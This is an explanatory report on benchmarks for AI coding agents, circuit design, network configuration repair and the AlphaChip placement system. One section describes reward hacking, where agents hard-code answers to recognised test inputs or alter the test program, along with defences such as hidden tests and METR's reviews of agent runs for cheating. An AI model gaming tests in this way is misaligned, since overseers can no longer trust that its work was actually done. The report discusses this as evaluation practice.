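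Several newer benchmarks still leave room for improvement. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that agents in DeepSWE get a brief request and have to write about 5.5 times as much code as in SWE-bench Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% on version 1.1, barely ahead of the cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol at 72.7% (Digitalic, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The gap was much wider on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work by typing commands, with Astra at 57.9% and Sol at 37.3% (ASCII.jp, *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*). On FrontierSWE v2, another coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 69.9% in November, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*).

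Scores are lower on Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, which requires a patch good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Franzen (2026) reports scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

Many of these figures come from the makers, who choose the settings. In the FrontierCode comparison, Fable ran at a very high effort setting and Carbon at a medium one. More effort doesn't always raise the score. Fable scored lower at its maximum setting, which cost an average of $44.70 per task, than at a cheaper one.

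### The length of task an agent can finish

A percentage score depends on how hard the tasks are, so a manager can't use it to judge how large a job to hand over. METR tries to measure this with what it calls a time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Then it has each model try every task six times and fits a curve to the results.

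The curve gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the general formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% reliability, 1/p − 1 is a quarter, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1. The drop was steeper for GPT-5, released in August 2025. tdo (2025) noted at the time, in *tdko's Shortform*, that its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Those two values imply a β of about 0.8, and the same curve would put the 99% horizon at roughly half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more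 very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The half-minute figure is therefore an extrapolation, but it shows how much shorter the horizon can be when a job has to succeed nearly every time.

Horizons have grown very fast. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. The uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50% horizon of around 16 hours (Marcus, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*) and an 80% horizon of 4 hours (Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

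Models have improved since May, so those figures are probably too low for today's best models. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based this on an index of general capability, not on agents' attempts at tasks of that length.

METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities needed for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Models did better on work that a program can check than on work that needs judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none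 of the tests useful.

Marcus fairly objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't address reliability, although METR also publishes horizons for 80% success and finds that they follow a very similar trend. The horizons also have a statistical problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated them for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

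Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial to support large claims about automation. METR had itself listed many of the ways they differ from real work: a program can score every task, none requires dealing with other people, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. The people METR timed were also new to the tasks, as a new hire or freelancer would be, and someone who knew the code would often be faster. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

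Data from inside companies suggest that agents can reliably complete only much shorter tasks than METR's results imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. From the OpenAI data, Naam calculates an 80% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time) of about 16 minutes, after allowing for vague or impossible requests. He gives about 9 minutes for similar data from Google. Extrapolating METR's results gives a horizon of nearly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

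Naam's figures depend on such adjustments, and companies may define a task and its length differently from METR. Even so, the company data seem the better guide to what an agent can do unsupervised in a large, untidy code base. They also show that success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

### Circuit code

RTL benchmarks work in a similar way, with a simulator running the tests. VerilogEval contains small problems, such as designing a counter that goes from 0 to 9 and starts again. The model gets a description of the circuit and a list of its inputs and outputs, and it writes the Verilog. The grader compiles the code, simulates it with chosen inputs, and compares its outputs with those of a correct design at each clock tick, so a counter that runs on to 10 fails at the tenth tick.

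The best systems now score above 95% on the most widely used benchmark of this kind, according to *ChipCraftBrain* (2026). Its typical answer is only 16 lines long, so the benchmark no longer separates good systems from very good ones.

Nvidia's CVDP benchmark, described in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), is broader. Hardware projects have far fewer public repositories and resolved issues than software does, so Nvidia couldn't simply copy SWE-bench's method. Instead, about 35 experienced hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems, of which 783 passed quality checks. These fall into 13 categories, including writing, changing and debugging RTL and writing tests for it. The model answers directly in 617 of the problems, and the other 166 are for agents.

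*ACE-RTL* (2026) reports that CVDP separates models better than earlier benchmarks did. It also describes CVDP's problem statements and code as several orders of magnitude longer than VerilogEval's. That can't be right for the part of CVDP that researchers commonly use, because ChipCraftBrain gives an average of 43 lines of code for that part, less than three times VerilogEval's 16.

That part consists of 302 code-generation problems:

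| Type of problem | Number |
|---|---|
| Completing unfinished RTL | 94 |
| Writing RTL from a specification | 78 |
| Modifying existing RTL | 55 |
| Cleaning up or optimising RTL | 40 |
| Fixing bugs | 35 |

A percentage on CVDP means little unless its source states which problems it covers. *Arch* (2026), which introduces a new hardware language, leaves out another 15 of the 302 because they don't suit a language meant for writing designs from scratch. Neither paper's selection includes CVDP's problems on writing testbenches (programs that exercise a design) and assertions (statements that must always hold in it). The direct-answer format has 187 of these, and grading them requires a commercial simulator from the EDA company Cadence. A perfect score on the 302 would therefore show only that a system can write and repair modules, not whether it can verify a design.

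Verifying a circuit module is harder than writing one. The writer starts with a description of the module's behavior and its input and output signals, and a benchmark also supplies the test. Verification requires deciding what could go wrong, creating the conditions for it and working out how the design should respond. A good testbench must also pass a correct design and fail every faulty one.

The number of cases also grows quickly. Two modules with 1,000 states each can be in up to a million combined states, and many faults appear only in the combinations. Suppose one module sends data to another. The sender waits for a "ready" signal before it announces that it has data, and the receiver waits for that announcement before it signals "ready". Each module can pass its own test because the testbench sends the signal that the module is waiting for, but once the two are connected, both wait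 forever. Much of the work in a chip project is checking, which scores for writing modules do not measure.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

The fixes for the issues in SWE-bench are public, so a model may have learned some of them in training. An agent may also find the fix while it works, because a repository's history normally includes changes made after the issue was reported. To guard against this, the research group Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off network access, as its *SWE-bench Verified* describes. Neither precaution helps if the model learned the fix in training.

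Researchers can look for such memorisation by testing models on code that was never public. On SWE-bench Pro in 2025, Scale Labs found that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones. Memorised fixes or harder private projects could explain the drop, and the comparison can't separate the two.

DeepSWE avoids the problem differently, using tasks that people wrote from scratch, so no published fix existed for a model to learn. GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE and 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58% and 69.2% respectively. The two benchmarks differ in difficulty and set-up, so small differences mean little. But if the models had mostly been reproducing old fixes, both should have done far worse on the new tasks, and neither did. Leakage may inflate scores, and perhaps change which model ranks first, but it can't explain most of what these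 agents can do.

Faulty tests can make scores too low or too high. A test may fail correct patches because it requires an exact error message that the issue never mentioned, or pass wrong patches because it checks too little. Nvidia discarded 40% of its engineers' problems and acknowledges in its paper that the remaining errors may cap the highest possible score. The audit of CLEVER showed how many faults can survive in a published benchmark. These faults matter most when scores are high. If a model scores 95%, some of the missing 5% may be broken tasks, and a higher score could mean that the model had learned to match the faults.

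The testing framework can also be at fault. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it found and fixed several problems in the framework it used for its own runs. It then checked its set-up by reproducing a score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

### Passing the test without doing the job

An agent that can run tests can also look for ways to pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. It might write code that recognises the tests' inputs and returns the expected answers, or it might alter the program that runs the tests. Hidden tests make it harder to recognise the inputs, and running the final tests in a clean copy of the project guards against an altered test program.

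These defences aren't complete. METR still looks for cheating in its agents' runs, using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before it finalises the scores. Few benchmark reports state how often agents cheat, though the Vero study of verified repositories does. A score deserves less trust if nobody checked the runs for cheating, especially if the model was trained on rewards from tests.

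Maintainers, the people who run a project, may reject a patch even if it passes the tests without cheating, because they also care whether the code is clear, follows the project's conventions and avoids needless changes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor quality or breaches of convention. Maintainers also reject patches written by people, so the figure would be more informative alongside a rejection rate for human patches. In addition, a contributor can usually revise a rejected patch in response to comments, whereas an agent in a benchmark gets none.

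Senior SWE-Bench puts numbers on the difference between working code and good code. It has a "basic" score for passing tests of behaviour and a "tasteful" score that adds standards of quality and design. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these results for July 2026:

| Model | Basic | Tasteful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
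| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 wrote the most code that passed the tests but came last on quality. Only a little over a quarter of its working code also met the quality standards, compared with more than 60% for Fable 5. The quality score has a weakness too, because it depends on a judge and on lists of design preferences that another team might not share.

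Results on FrontierCode support the same conclusion. In June 2026 Fable 5 scored about 80% on SWE-bench Pro but 29.3% on the first version of FrontierCode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. The gap comes partly from harder tasks and partly from stricter marking. The November scores on version 2.0 suggest that models have improved on FrontierCode too, although the two versions aren't directly comparable.

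In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's overall capability index, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

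## Benchmarks of network configuration

Routers and firewalls filter traffic with access lists, in which each line permits or denies a range of addresses. Suppose every computer in a company has an address beginning with 10, and all of them may reach the payroll servers except those in the guest office, whose addresses begin with 10.1.2. An engineer writes this list for the router in front of the servers:

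permit 10.0.0.0/8
deny 10.1.2.0/24

The number after the slash is how many leading bits of the address must match, so the first line covers every address beginning with 10 and the second covers only the guest office. The router checks the lines from the top and applies the first one that matches. A packet from 10.1.2.7 matches the first line and goes through, so the denial never applies. The router accepts both lines without reporting an error, and the guests can reach payroll until someone swaps the lines.

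### Text and behaviour

The faulty list contains exactly the same words as the correct one, so a measure that compares configurations only by counting words would score them as identical.

Text comparison also marks down correct answers. *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (Politis, 2026) shows several ways to switch on OSPF, a common routing protocol, on all four ports of a router. One version uses a single line covering a wide range of addresses, and another uses four lines naming one address each. They have the same effect, but their text similarity is only about 0.55, where 1 means identical.

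The better test is to compute what the network would do. Batfish, a network verifier, reads the configuration files and simulates the messages the routers would exchange. From this it computes the data plane (where each router would send traffic) without any live devices. A program can then follow the traffic from the guest office and report that it reaches payroll. This method is called data-plane verification and is a form of formal verification.

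NetConfEval, an early benchmark of language models from 2024, had four kinds of task. Red Hat Research Quarterly lists them as turning plain-language requirements into formal specifications, turning such requirements into function calls, coding routing algorithms, and writing device configurations. Small models could write the specifications, but writing code to control a network required a model of GPT-4's class, according to KTH's *NetConfEval accepted at CoNEXT 2024*.

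Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, paired GPT-4 with Batfish and other checkers. In one experiment, GPT-4 translated a Cisco configuration into Juniper's language, with the original as the specification. After about 20 automatic prompts and two from a person, the checkers found no errors in the translation.

In the other experiment, GPT-4 configured seven routers so that internet providers connected to the network couldn't send traffic to each other through it. The plan was to tag each route with the provider it came from and block tagged routes on the way out. GPT-4 put four tags into one condition, so the filter blocked only routes that carried all four. Batfish produced an example of a route that got through, but GPT-4 still couldn't correct the filter until a person told it to give each tag its own block. GPT-4 is long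 out of date, and the numbers of prompts it needed are weak evidence about current models. But the mistake resembles the one in the payroll list, because every line was valid and the logic was wrong.

### Repairing a broken network

In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) object that earlier benchmarks were small and relied on text similarity or simple connection tests. Their benchmark, Cornetto, released in April 2026, evaluates every repair by the network's computed behaviour.

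Companies keep their real configurations secret, so Cornetto generates its own for maps of real networks with 20 to 754 nodes. The configurations average about 16,000 lines per network. Cornetto has 27 types of fault, including mismatched address ranges on the two ends of a link, swapped inbound and outbound filters, and a denial at the top of an access list, which stops the permissions below it from applying. It combines these into 77 sets of one to eight faults, which together cover every feasible pair of types. It applies each set to a small, a medium and a large network, giving 231 scenarios.

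Cornetto describes behaviour with four kinds of statement, called predicates:

- **Reachability:** traffic from a given router can reach a given range of addresses.
- **Isolation:** traffic from the router can't reach those addresses.
- **Waypointing:** traffic from the router to those addresses always passes through another named router, such as one with a firewall.
- **Load balancing:** traffic from the router to those addresses is spread over a given number of paths.

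Batfish simulates the working network, and a second program extracts every predicate that holds in it, about 12,700 on average, to form the specification. Cornetto adds the faults, repeats the calculation and lists the predicates that no longer hold. The faults change 0.44% of the configuration lines on average, but in the worst case they break nearly half the predicates. The model receives the network map, the faulty configuration files and the list of broken predicates. It must name the faulty routers, explain what is wrong and write the edits. Cornetto then applies the edits and checks the whole specification again.

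It calculates two scores from three counts: predicates the repair restored (fixed), broken predicates it left broken (unfixed), and predicates that held before the repair but not after (regressed).

fix rate = fixed / (fixed + unfixed + regressed)

regression rate = regressed / (fixed + unfixed + regressed)

Suppose 100 predicates should hold and a fault breaks eight of them. A model's repair restores six, leaves two broken and breaks four others. These add up to 12, so the fix rate is 6/12, or 50%, and the regression rate is 4/12, or 33%. The repair restored three quarters of what the fault had broken, but its fix rate is lower because the formula also counts the four newly broken predicates. The network now has six broken predicates, down from eight. A model that changes nothing has a regression rate of zero, so the regression rate means little without the fix rate.

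A scenario counts as solved only if the repair restores everything and breaks nothing. These are the results for the nine models:

| Model | Fix rate | Regression rate | Solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% | $0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% | $0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% | $0.18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% | $0.11 |
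| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% | $0.42 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.2% | 5.4% | 17.3% | $0.28 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% | $0.02 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.5% | 4.9% | about 3% | $0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | 2.0% | about 1% | not given |

(The paper prints the last two solved rates as 0.03 and 0.01 in a column of percentages. They are almost certainly fractions, because a single scenario out of 231 is already 0.4%.)

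The best model restored nearly 60% of the lost behaviour on average but completely solved only about a quarter of the scenarios. Claude 4.5 Opus had a much lower fix rate than GPT-5.2 but solved almost as many scenarios, with well under half the regression rate. An operator who would reject any incomplete repair might reasonably prefer Claude 4.5 Opus. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest regression rate, but only because it repaired almost nothing.

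Models did worse on larger networks. They also did worse when there were more faults, because they tended to find some of the real causes and stop there. They almost always did worse with only the faulty files, which an operator couldn't isolate in practice, than with the whole configuration. The healthy routers' settings evidently help a model infer what the faulty ones should contain.

Cornetto is easier than real repair work in one respect, because it gives the model an exact list of what is broken, whereas an operator usually starts from alarms and complaints. The benchmark also needs a known working configuration to produce its specification, and an operator who had one could often restore it instead of making a repair. It checks the network only with every link working, so a repair could remove a backup path and still get a full score.

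### Repair with a verifier at hand

The models in that table had one attempt each, with a retry only if the program couldn't read their answer, and all of them are now several releases old. Some of the same researchers tried a better arrangement two months later. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, let agents open files as needed, make edits one at a time, undo them, and in some runs call Cornetto's verifier before submitting. GPT-5 mini gave these results:

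| Set-up | Fix rate | Regression rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 33.9% | 13.3% | $0.018 |
| Agent without verifier, up to 30 steps | 45.2% | 4.4% | $0.091 |
| Agent with verifier, up to 10 steps | 28.5% | 2.0% | $0.023 |
| Agent with verifier, up to 20 steps | 42.7% | 0.9% | $0.050 |
| Agent with verifier, up to 30 steps | 40.8% | 1.3% | $0.049 |

The verifier greatly reduced the damage but didn't help this model repair more. Asadli and colleagues suggest that it made the model more cautious. When the model had the verifier and also received the whole configuration at the start, so it didn't have to spend steps fetching files, its fix rate rose to 49.1% and its regression rate stayed at 1.3%. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did worse when it received everything at the start than when it fetched files itself.

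These agents had unusually good feedback because the verifier gave them the same report that determined their final score. Even so, in most cases they either failed to restore the lost behaviour or broke something else in the repair. This suggests that the hard part is finding the cause among thousands of lines, which a verifier that lists symptoms doesn't help with. Better models might change the fix rates more than any new tools would, but neither paper tested the models released later in 2026.

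### Configuring routers that respond

NetConfArena, which Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University released in August 2026, tests whether an agent can configure a network that is already running. The network runs in an emulator, where the agent types commands and sees the routers' replies. The routers' own software produces the network's behaviour, whereas Batfish calculates it from a model of how routers work.

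The agent has 20 turns and five possible actions: read a configuration, apply commands, run a diagnostic command, wait for the routers to settle, and submit. Hidden tests then run diagnostic commands and check, for example, whether a router has chosen the intended next hop. The researchers built 96 task templates from manuals, tutorials and practice exercises, and made five versions of each with different addresses and other details. They ran four models on these 480 tasks, with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons at length before acting, making 3,840 runs in all.

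One successful run shows why the router's replies matter. The agent had to control the paths to three groups of addresses by adding penalties to routes. The router rejected the first penalty because the agent had typed the command in the wrong mode, so the agent entered it again correctly. It then added a penalty for another group on the same port. The port could hold only one penalty in each direction, so the router deleted the first without warning. Three turns later, the agent checked the routes and found traffic on the wrong path, which a model that had to write everything at once could not have done. The agent then read the configuration, restored the first penalty and put the other one on a different router.

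The scores varied widely:

| Model | Thinking | Average share of tests passed | Tasks fully passed | Text match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | off | 96.1% | 85.2% | 0.796 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | on | 93.3% | 79.4% | 0.739 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | on | 86.2% | 73.8% | 0.692 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | off | 91.4% | 65.6% | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 72.8% | 42.1% | 0.682 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 65.6% | 23.3% | 0.684 |
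| Qwen3-8B | on | 45.7% | 9.4% | 0.582 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 33.7% | 4.6% | 0.508 |

The last column gives a text score, which compares the agent's changes with a reference configuration. The results confirm that this score is a poor guide to whether the agent completed the task. Qwen3-8B without thinking completed fewer than one task in 20 but still had a text score above 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed many more tasks with thinking on than with it off, but its text score was lower.

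DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model, scored lower with thinking on because it sometimes requested several actions in one turn, which the interface doesn't allow. After the error message, it submitted the task without having configured anything. This happened in 7.9% of its runs with thinking on and never with thinking off, so a better harness could probably recover some of the lost score.

Other failures had more to do with networking. Some agents didn't know the right command for a protocol and used a method from another protocol. Some kept running diagnostics until they ran out of turns. Others replaced the addresses in the task with their own, producing a configuration that was consistent but was for a different network. Results also varied a lot between versions of the same template, so one success with a feature doesn't show that an agent can configure it reliably.

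DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 85% on NetConfArena can't be compared with GPT-5.2's 25% on Cornetto, because NetConfArena's networks are small, its agents see the effect of each command, and they mostly add settings instead of finding faults in thousands of lines of configuration. NetConfArena also has no regression rate. Its hidden tests cover only what the task asks for and the prohibitions it states, so an agent could pass every test while opening a path that the task doesn't mention, such as the one from the guest office to payroll. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and plan to add formal verification, which would bring the benchmark closer to Cornetto.

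### Smaller tests

In a study from October 2026, Politis gave the free versions of three chatbots a diagram of six routers in two connected networks and asked once for all the configurations. Politis then pasted the answers into emulated routers and compared the resulting routing tables with the correct ones. ChatGPT's configurations produced complete tables on all six routers. Gemini's produced complete tables on the two border routers, but the other four had only a third of the routes they needed because the border routers never passed on the routes they had learned from the other network. With Le Chat's configurations, each router had about a sixth of the routes it needed.

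Even Gemini's two perfect scores are too high. Its border routers had routes to the far network, but the routers inside that network had no route back, so replies would have been lost. A reachability check in both directions would have caught this. The score also assumes that there are no wrong extra routes, so it can't detect a leak. The study tested one small network and gave each chatbot one attempt, so it is better evidence of how such configurations fail than of which chatbot is best.

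Checking only the syntax is easier still, and it helps. Lin, Zhou and Yu (2025), in *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control*, had GPT-4o write settings for a four-device network in YANG, a structured format that doesn't depend on the manufacturer. Across 39 attempts, only a third of the outputs were well formed at first. A syntax checker sent the errors back to the model, which corrected 87.5% of them within five rounds. People then judged about 77% of the outputs ready to deploy. The remaining errors were in the meaning, including missing denials in access lists, which a syntax checker can't find because a list without its denial is still syntactically valid.

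Judging a configuration's meaning by reading it can overlook whether a router would accept the commands. In *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca (2025) scored a small model's answers to 99 requests without computing any network behaviour. They counted 74% as meeting the goal but only 57% as having fully correct syntax. At least 17% of the answers therefore counted as meeting the goal despite syntax errors that might have made a router refuse some of the commands.

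### Should models translate and leave the reasoning to solvers?

In all these tests, a language model has to work out how a network behaves, with or without help. Hè (2026), in *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*, argues that models shouldn't do this. Tracing the effect of a change through many routers takes many steps, and one mistake can make all the later steps wrong. A large network's files also contain more text than a model can take in. But models are good at translating one formal language into another, and a program can check a translation against evidence. Hè therefore proposes having the model translate the network's records into logical rules and a solver do the reasoning.

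Hè's system, TypoNet, starts with facts that operators already store, such as which port connects to which. A language model proposes general rules, for example that a router can't forward traffic through a port that is down. A second component looks for counterexamples in the network's records, such as a measurement showing that traffic arrived when the rule implies it couldn't. The model revises the rule, and the cycle repeats until a full pass finds no counterexamples. The solver can then answer questions by combining rules and facts, without calling the language model again.

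On an emulated network of 515 devices, this produced 128 rules in three hours for $18.60, with people supplying seven of them. The rules matched 97.4% of the behaviour held back for testing. When Hè moved them to a network more than twice as large, 118 of the 128 needed no change. In one example, the solver traced the effects of taking a port out of service through 23 rules and 11 hops in milliseconds. A language model given the same facts and a single attempt got only the one-hop case right, though an agent with tools would have been a fairer comparison.

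TypoNet also helped agents find faults. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for naming the faulty devices, which accounts for both missed faults and wrongly named devices, rose from 0.672 to 0.757 out of 1. With the same rules as plain text and no solver, the model scored 0.710, so nearly half of the improvement came from reading the rules and the rest from the solver. Without TypoNet, the strongest models reported faults on almost every healthy network. TypoNet cut these false alarms by a factor of two to three, which still leaves far too many for unattended monitoring.

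The proposal fixes an important problem, because a solver stays accurate beyond ten hops and always gives the same answer to the same question. When an answer is wrong, an engineer can trace it to a particular rule and, by correcting that rule, fix every answer that depended on it. But the solver only computes what a change would do. Something else still has to propose the change, and the Cornetto results suggest that giving a model a good checker doesn't make it much better at proposing changes.

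A wrong translation is a bigger problem, because the solver can then validly derive a false conclusion. Suppose the model writes a rule that a router blocks a packet if any line of its access list denies it. The rule ignores the order of the lines, but it gives the right answer for every list that puts its denials first, as careful engineers usually do. Given the payroll list, the solver would conclude from this rule that the guest office can't reach payroll, when in fact it can.

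TypoNet would catch the bad rule only if its evidence included a list with a permission above an overlapping denial, and a record of what happened to the traffic. Such evidence is scarcest for unusual mistakes, the ones operators most need to find. The search for counterexamples is effective where evidence exists. It caught 48 of the 50 wrong rules that Hè planted, and without it, agreement with the held-back behaviour dropped from 97.4% to 41%. The 41% figure also weakens the claim that models are good translators, since their unchecked rules were wrong about the network more often than right.

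Hand-written tools have the same weakness. According to Hè, people wrote the parts of Batfish that interpret each manufacturer's commands, and Batfish doesn't check these parts against evidence from the network itself, so a mistake in them silently affects every answer. This applies to Cornetto's scores too. Rules are worth testing against real measurements whether a person or a model wrote them. Running a proposed change on emulated routers as well would provide a second check that doesn't depend on the rules.

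A correct translation can also go out of date. Operators change large networks constantly, and Hè warns that a property proved on an old model may no longer hold in the live network. TypoNet's general rules also leave out manufacturer-specific features, which Hè says cause over 30% of failures in working networks, and they don't yet cover firewalls that track connections. Hè has tested the system only on emulated networks, where the records match the devices. In a working network, an engineer may have changed a router by hand without updating the records, and the solver's results could then be wrong for the real network even if its logic is sound.

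## Chip layout by reinforcement learning and the attempts to reproduce it

In 2021, Google researchers reported that an AI system could lay out part of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as engineers who took months. Google now calls the system AlphaChip and uses it in its own processors. Outsiders have been trying to reproduce the result since 2022. In their tests on public circuits, AlphaChip has mostly produced worse layouts than older methods.

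### Short wires without crowding

AlphaChip works on one section of a chip at a time. A section has up to a few hundred macros (large components, mostly memories) and millions of small standard cells, such as logic gates. The macros can't overlap, and the cells and wires have to fit around them. Long wires slow signals and use power, but packing everything close together leaves too little room for the wires.

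Engineers need to estimate the wiring before they know its routes. For each group of pins that must be connected, called a net, they take the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the pins. Half the rectangle's perimeter is the half-perimeter wirelength:

HPWL = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

For pins at (0,0), (3,1) and (1,4), x runs from 0 to 3 and y from 0 to 4, so the estimated wirelength is 3 + 4 = 7. Chip wires run horizontally and vertically, and 7 units of wire are enough to connect these pins, because a junction at (1,1) is 2, 2 and 3 units from them. With four or more pins, the real wiring may have to be longer than the estimate. A program compares layouts by adding up the estimates for all the nets in each one.

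### How AlphaChip places the macros

The method first appeared in a preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and then in *Nature* as *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021). Before placement begins, another program groups the standard cells into clusters. The system divides the area into a grid, typically about 30 by 30, and places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest. For each macro, a neural network assigns a probability to every grid cell. The system rules out grid cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense, and picks one of the rest according to the probabilities. Once all the macros are in place, a simpler method positions the clusters as if the wires were springs pulling connected parts together.

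Only then does the system receive a reward:

reward = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how much of the available routing space the wires would fill in the most crowded tenth of the grid. Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ set how much each counts. (Google's wirelength formula adds 1 in each direction, so the example above would give 9. This adds the same amount to every layout and doesn't change which is best.)

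Engineers want a finished chip that is fast and uses little power, and the reward is a proxy for those properties. A commercial tool can measure them, but it may take up to 72 hours per layout, and reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of layouts.

To place a macro well, the network needs information about what the macro connects to. A graph neural network represents each component as a list of numbers, based at first on its type, size and position. It calculates a list for each connection from the lists of the two components at its ends, then updates each component's list using the average of its connections' lists. After several rounds, a component's list also reflects parts of the circuit several connections away. Google first trained the graph network to predict the scores of 10,000 layouts, then built it into the placement system.

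Older methods start from scratch on every circuit, whereas AlphaChip can learn from earlier ones. For the main results, Google pre-trained AlphaChip for 48 hours on 20 sections of its AI processors (TPUs), then trained it for up to six hours on each new section.

### The original results

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested AlphaChip on five other TPU sections, comparing its layouts with those Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU. A commercial tool placed the standard cells and measured the results. Delay here means how late signals arrive, either on the worst path or summed over all late paths. Each pair of figures gives the engineers' result and then AlphaChip's, and lower is better.

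| Section | Worst delay (ps) | Total delay (ns) | Power (W) | Wirelength (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 | 3.74 / 3.59 | 51.12 / 51.29 |
| 2 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170 | 3.56 / 3.13 | 62.92 / 59.11 |
| 3 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 | 1.42 / 1.38 | 20.74 / 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 | 2.17 / 2.21 | 29.16 / 28.50 |
| 5 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141.0 | 3.23 / 3.28 | 37.99 / 36.59 |

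AlphaChip's layouts had a smaller worst delay than the engineers' on all five sections, and lower power and shorter wires on three. The engineers' layouts had a smaller total delay on three. The paper's claim that AlphaChip was "superior or comparable" to people in all key metrics is therefore slightly overstated, but the results are good given that AlphaChip took six hours.

The researchers also ran RePlAce, an academic placement program. Its layouts often used less wire than AlphaChip's, but the researchers judged three of the five unusable because of late signals or congestion.

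Their other comparison was with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that improves the score. If a change worsens the score by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/t), which helps it escape from layouts that no single change can improve. The "temperature" t falls during the run, so the method accepts fewer of these changes over time, from about 37% when t equals Δ to fewer than one in 20,000 when t is a tenth of Δ. Google's version produced 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip, despite using more computing time. That comparison leaves out AlphaChip's pre-training, which by the paper's method of counting took ten times as much computing as the six-hour run, though a company can use the same pre-trained model for many circuits.

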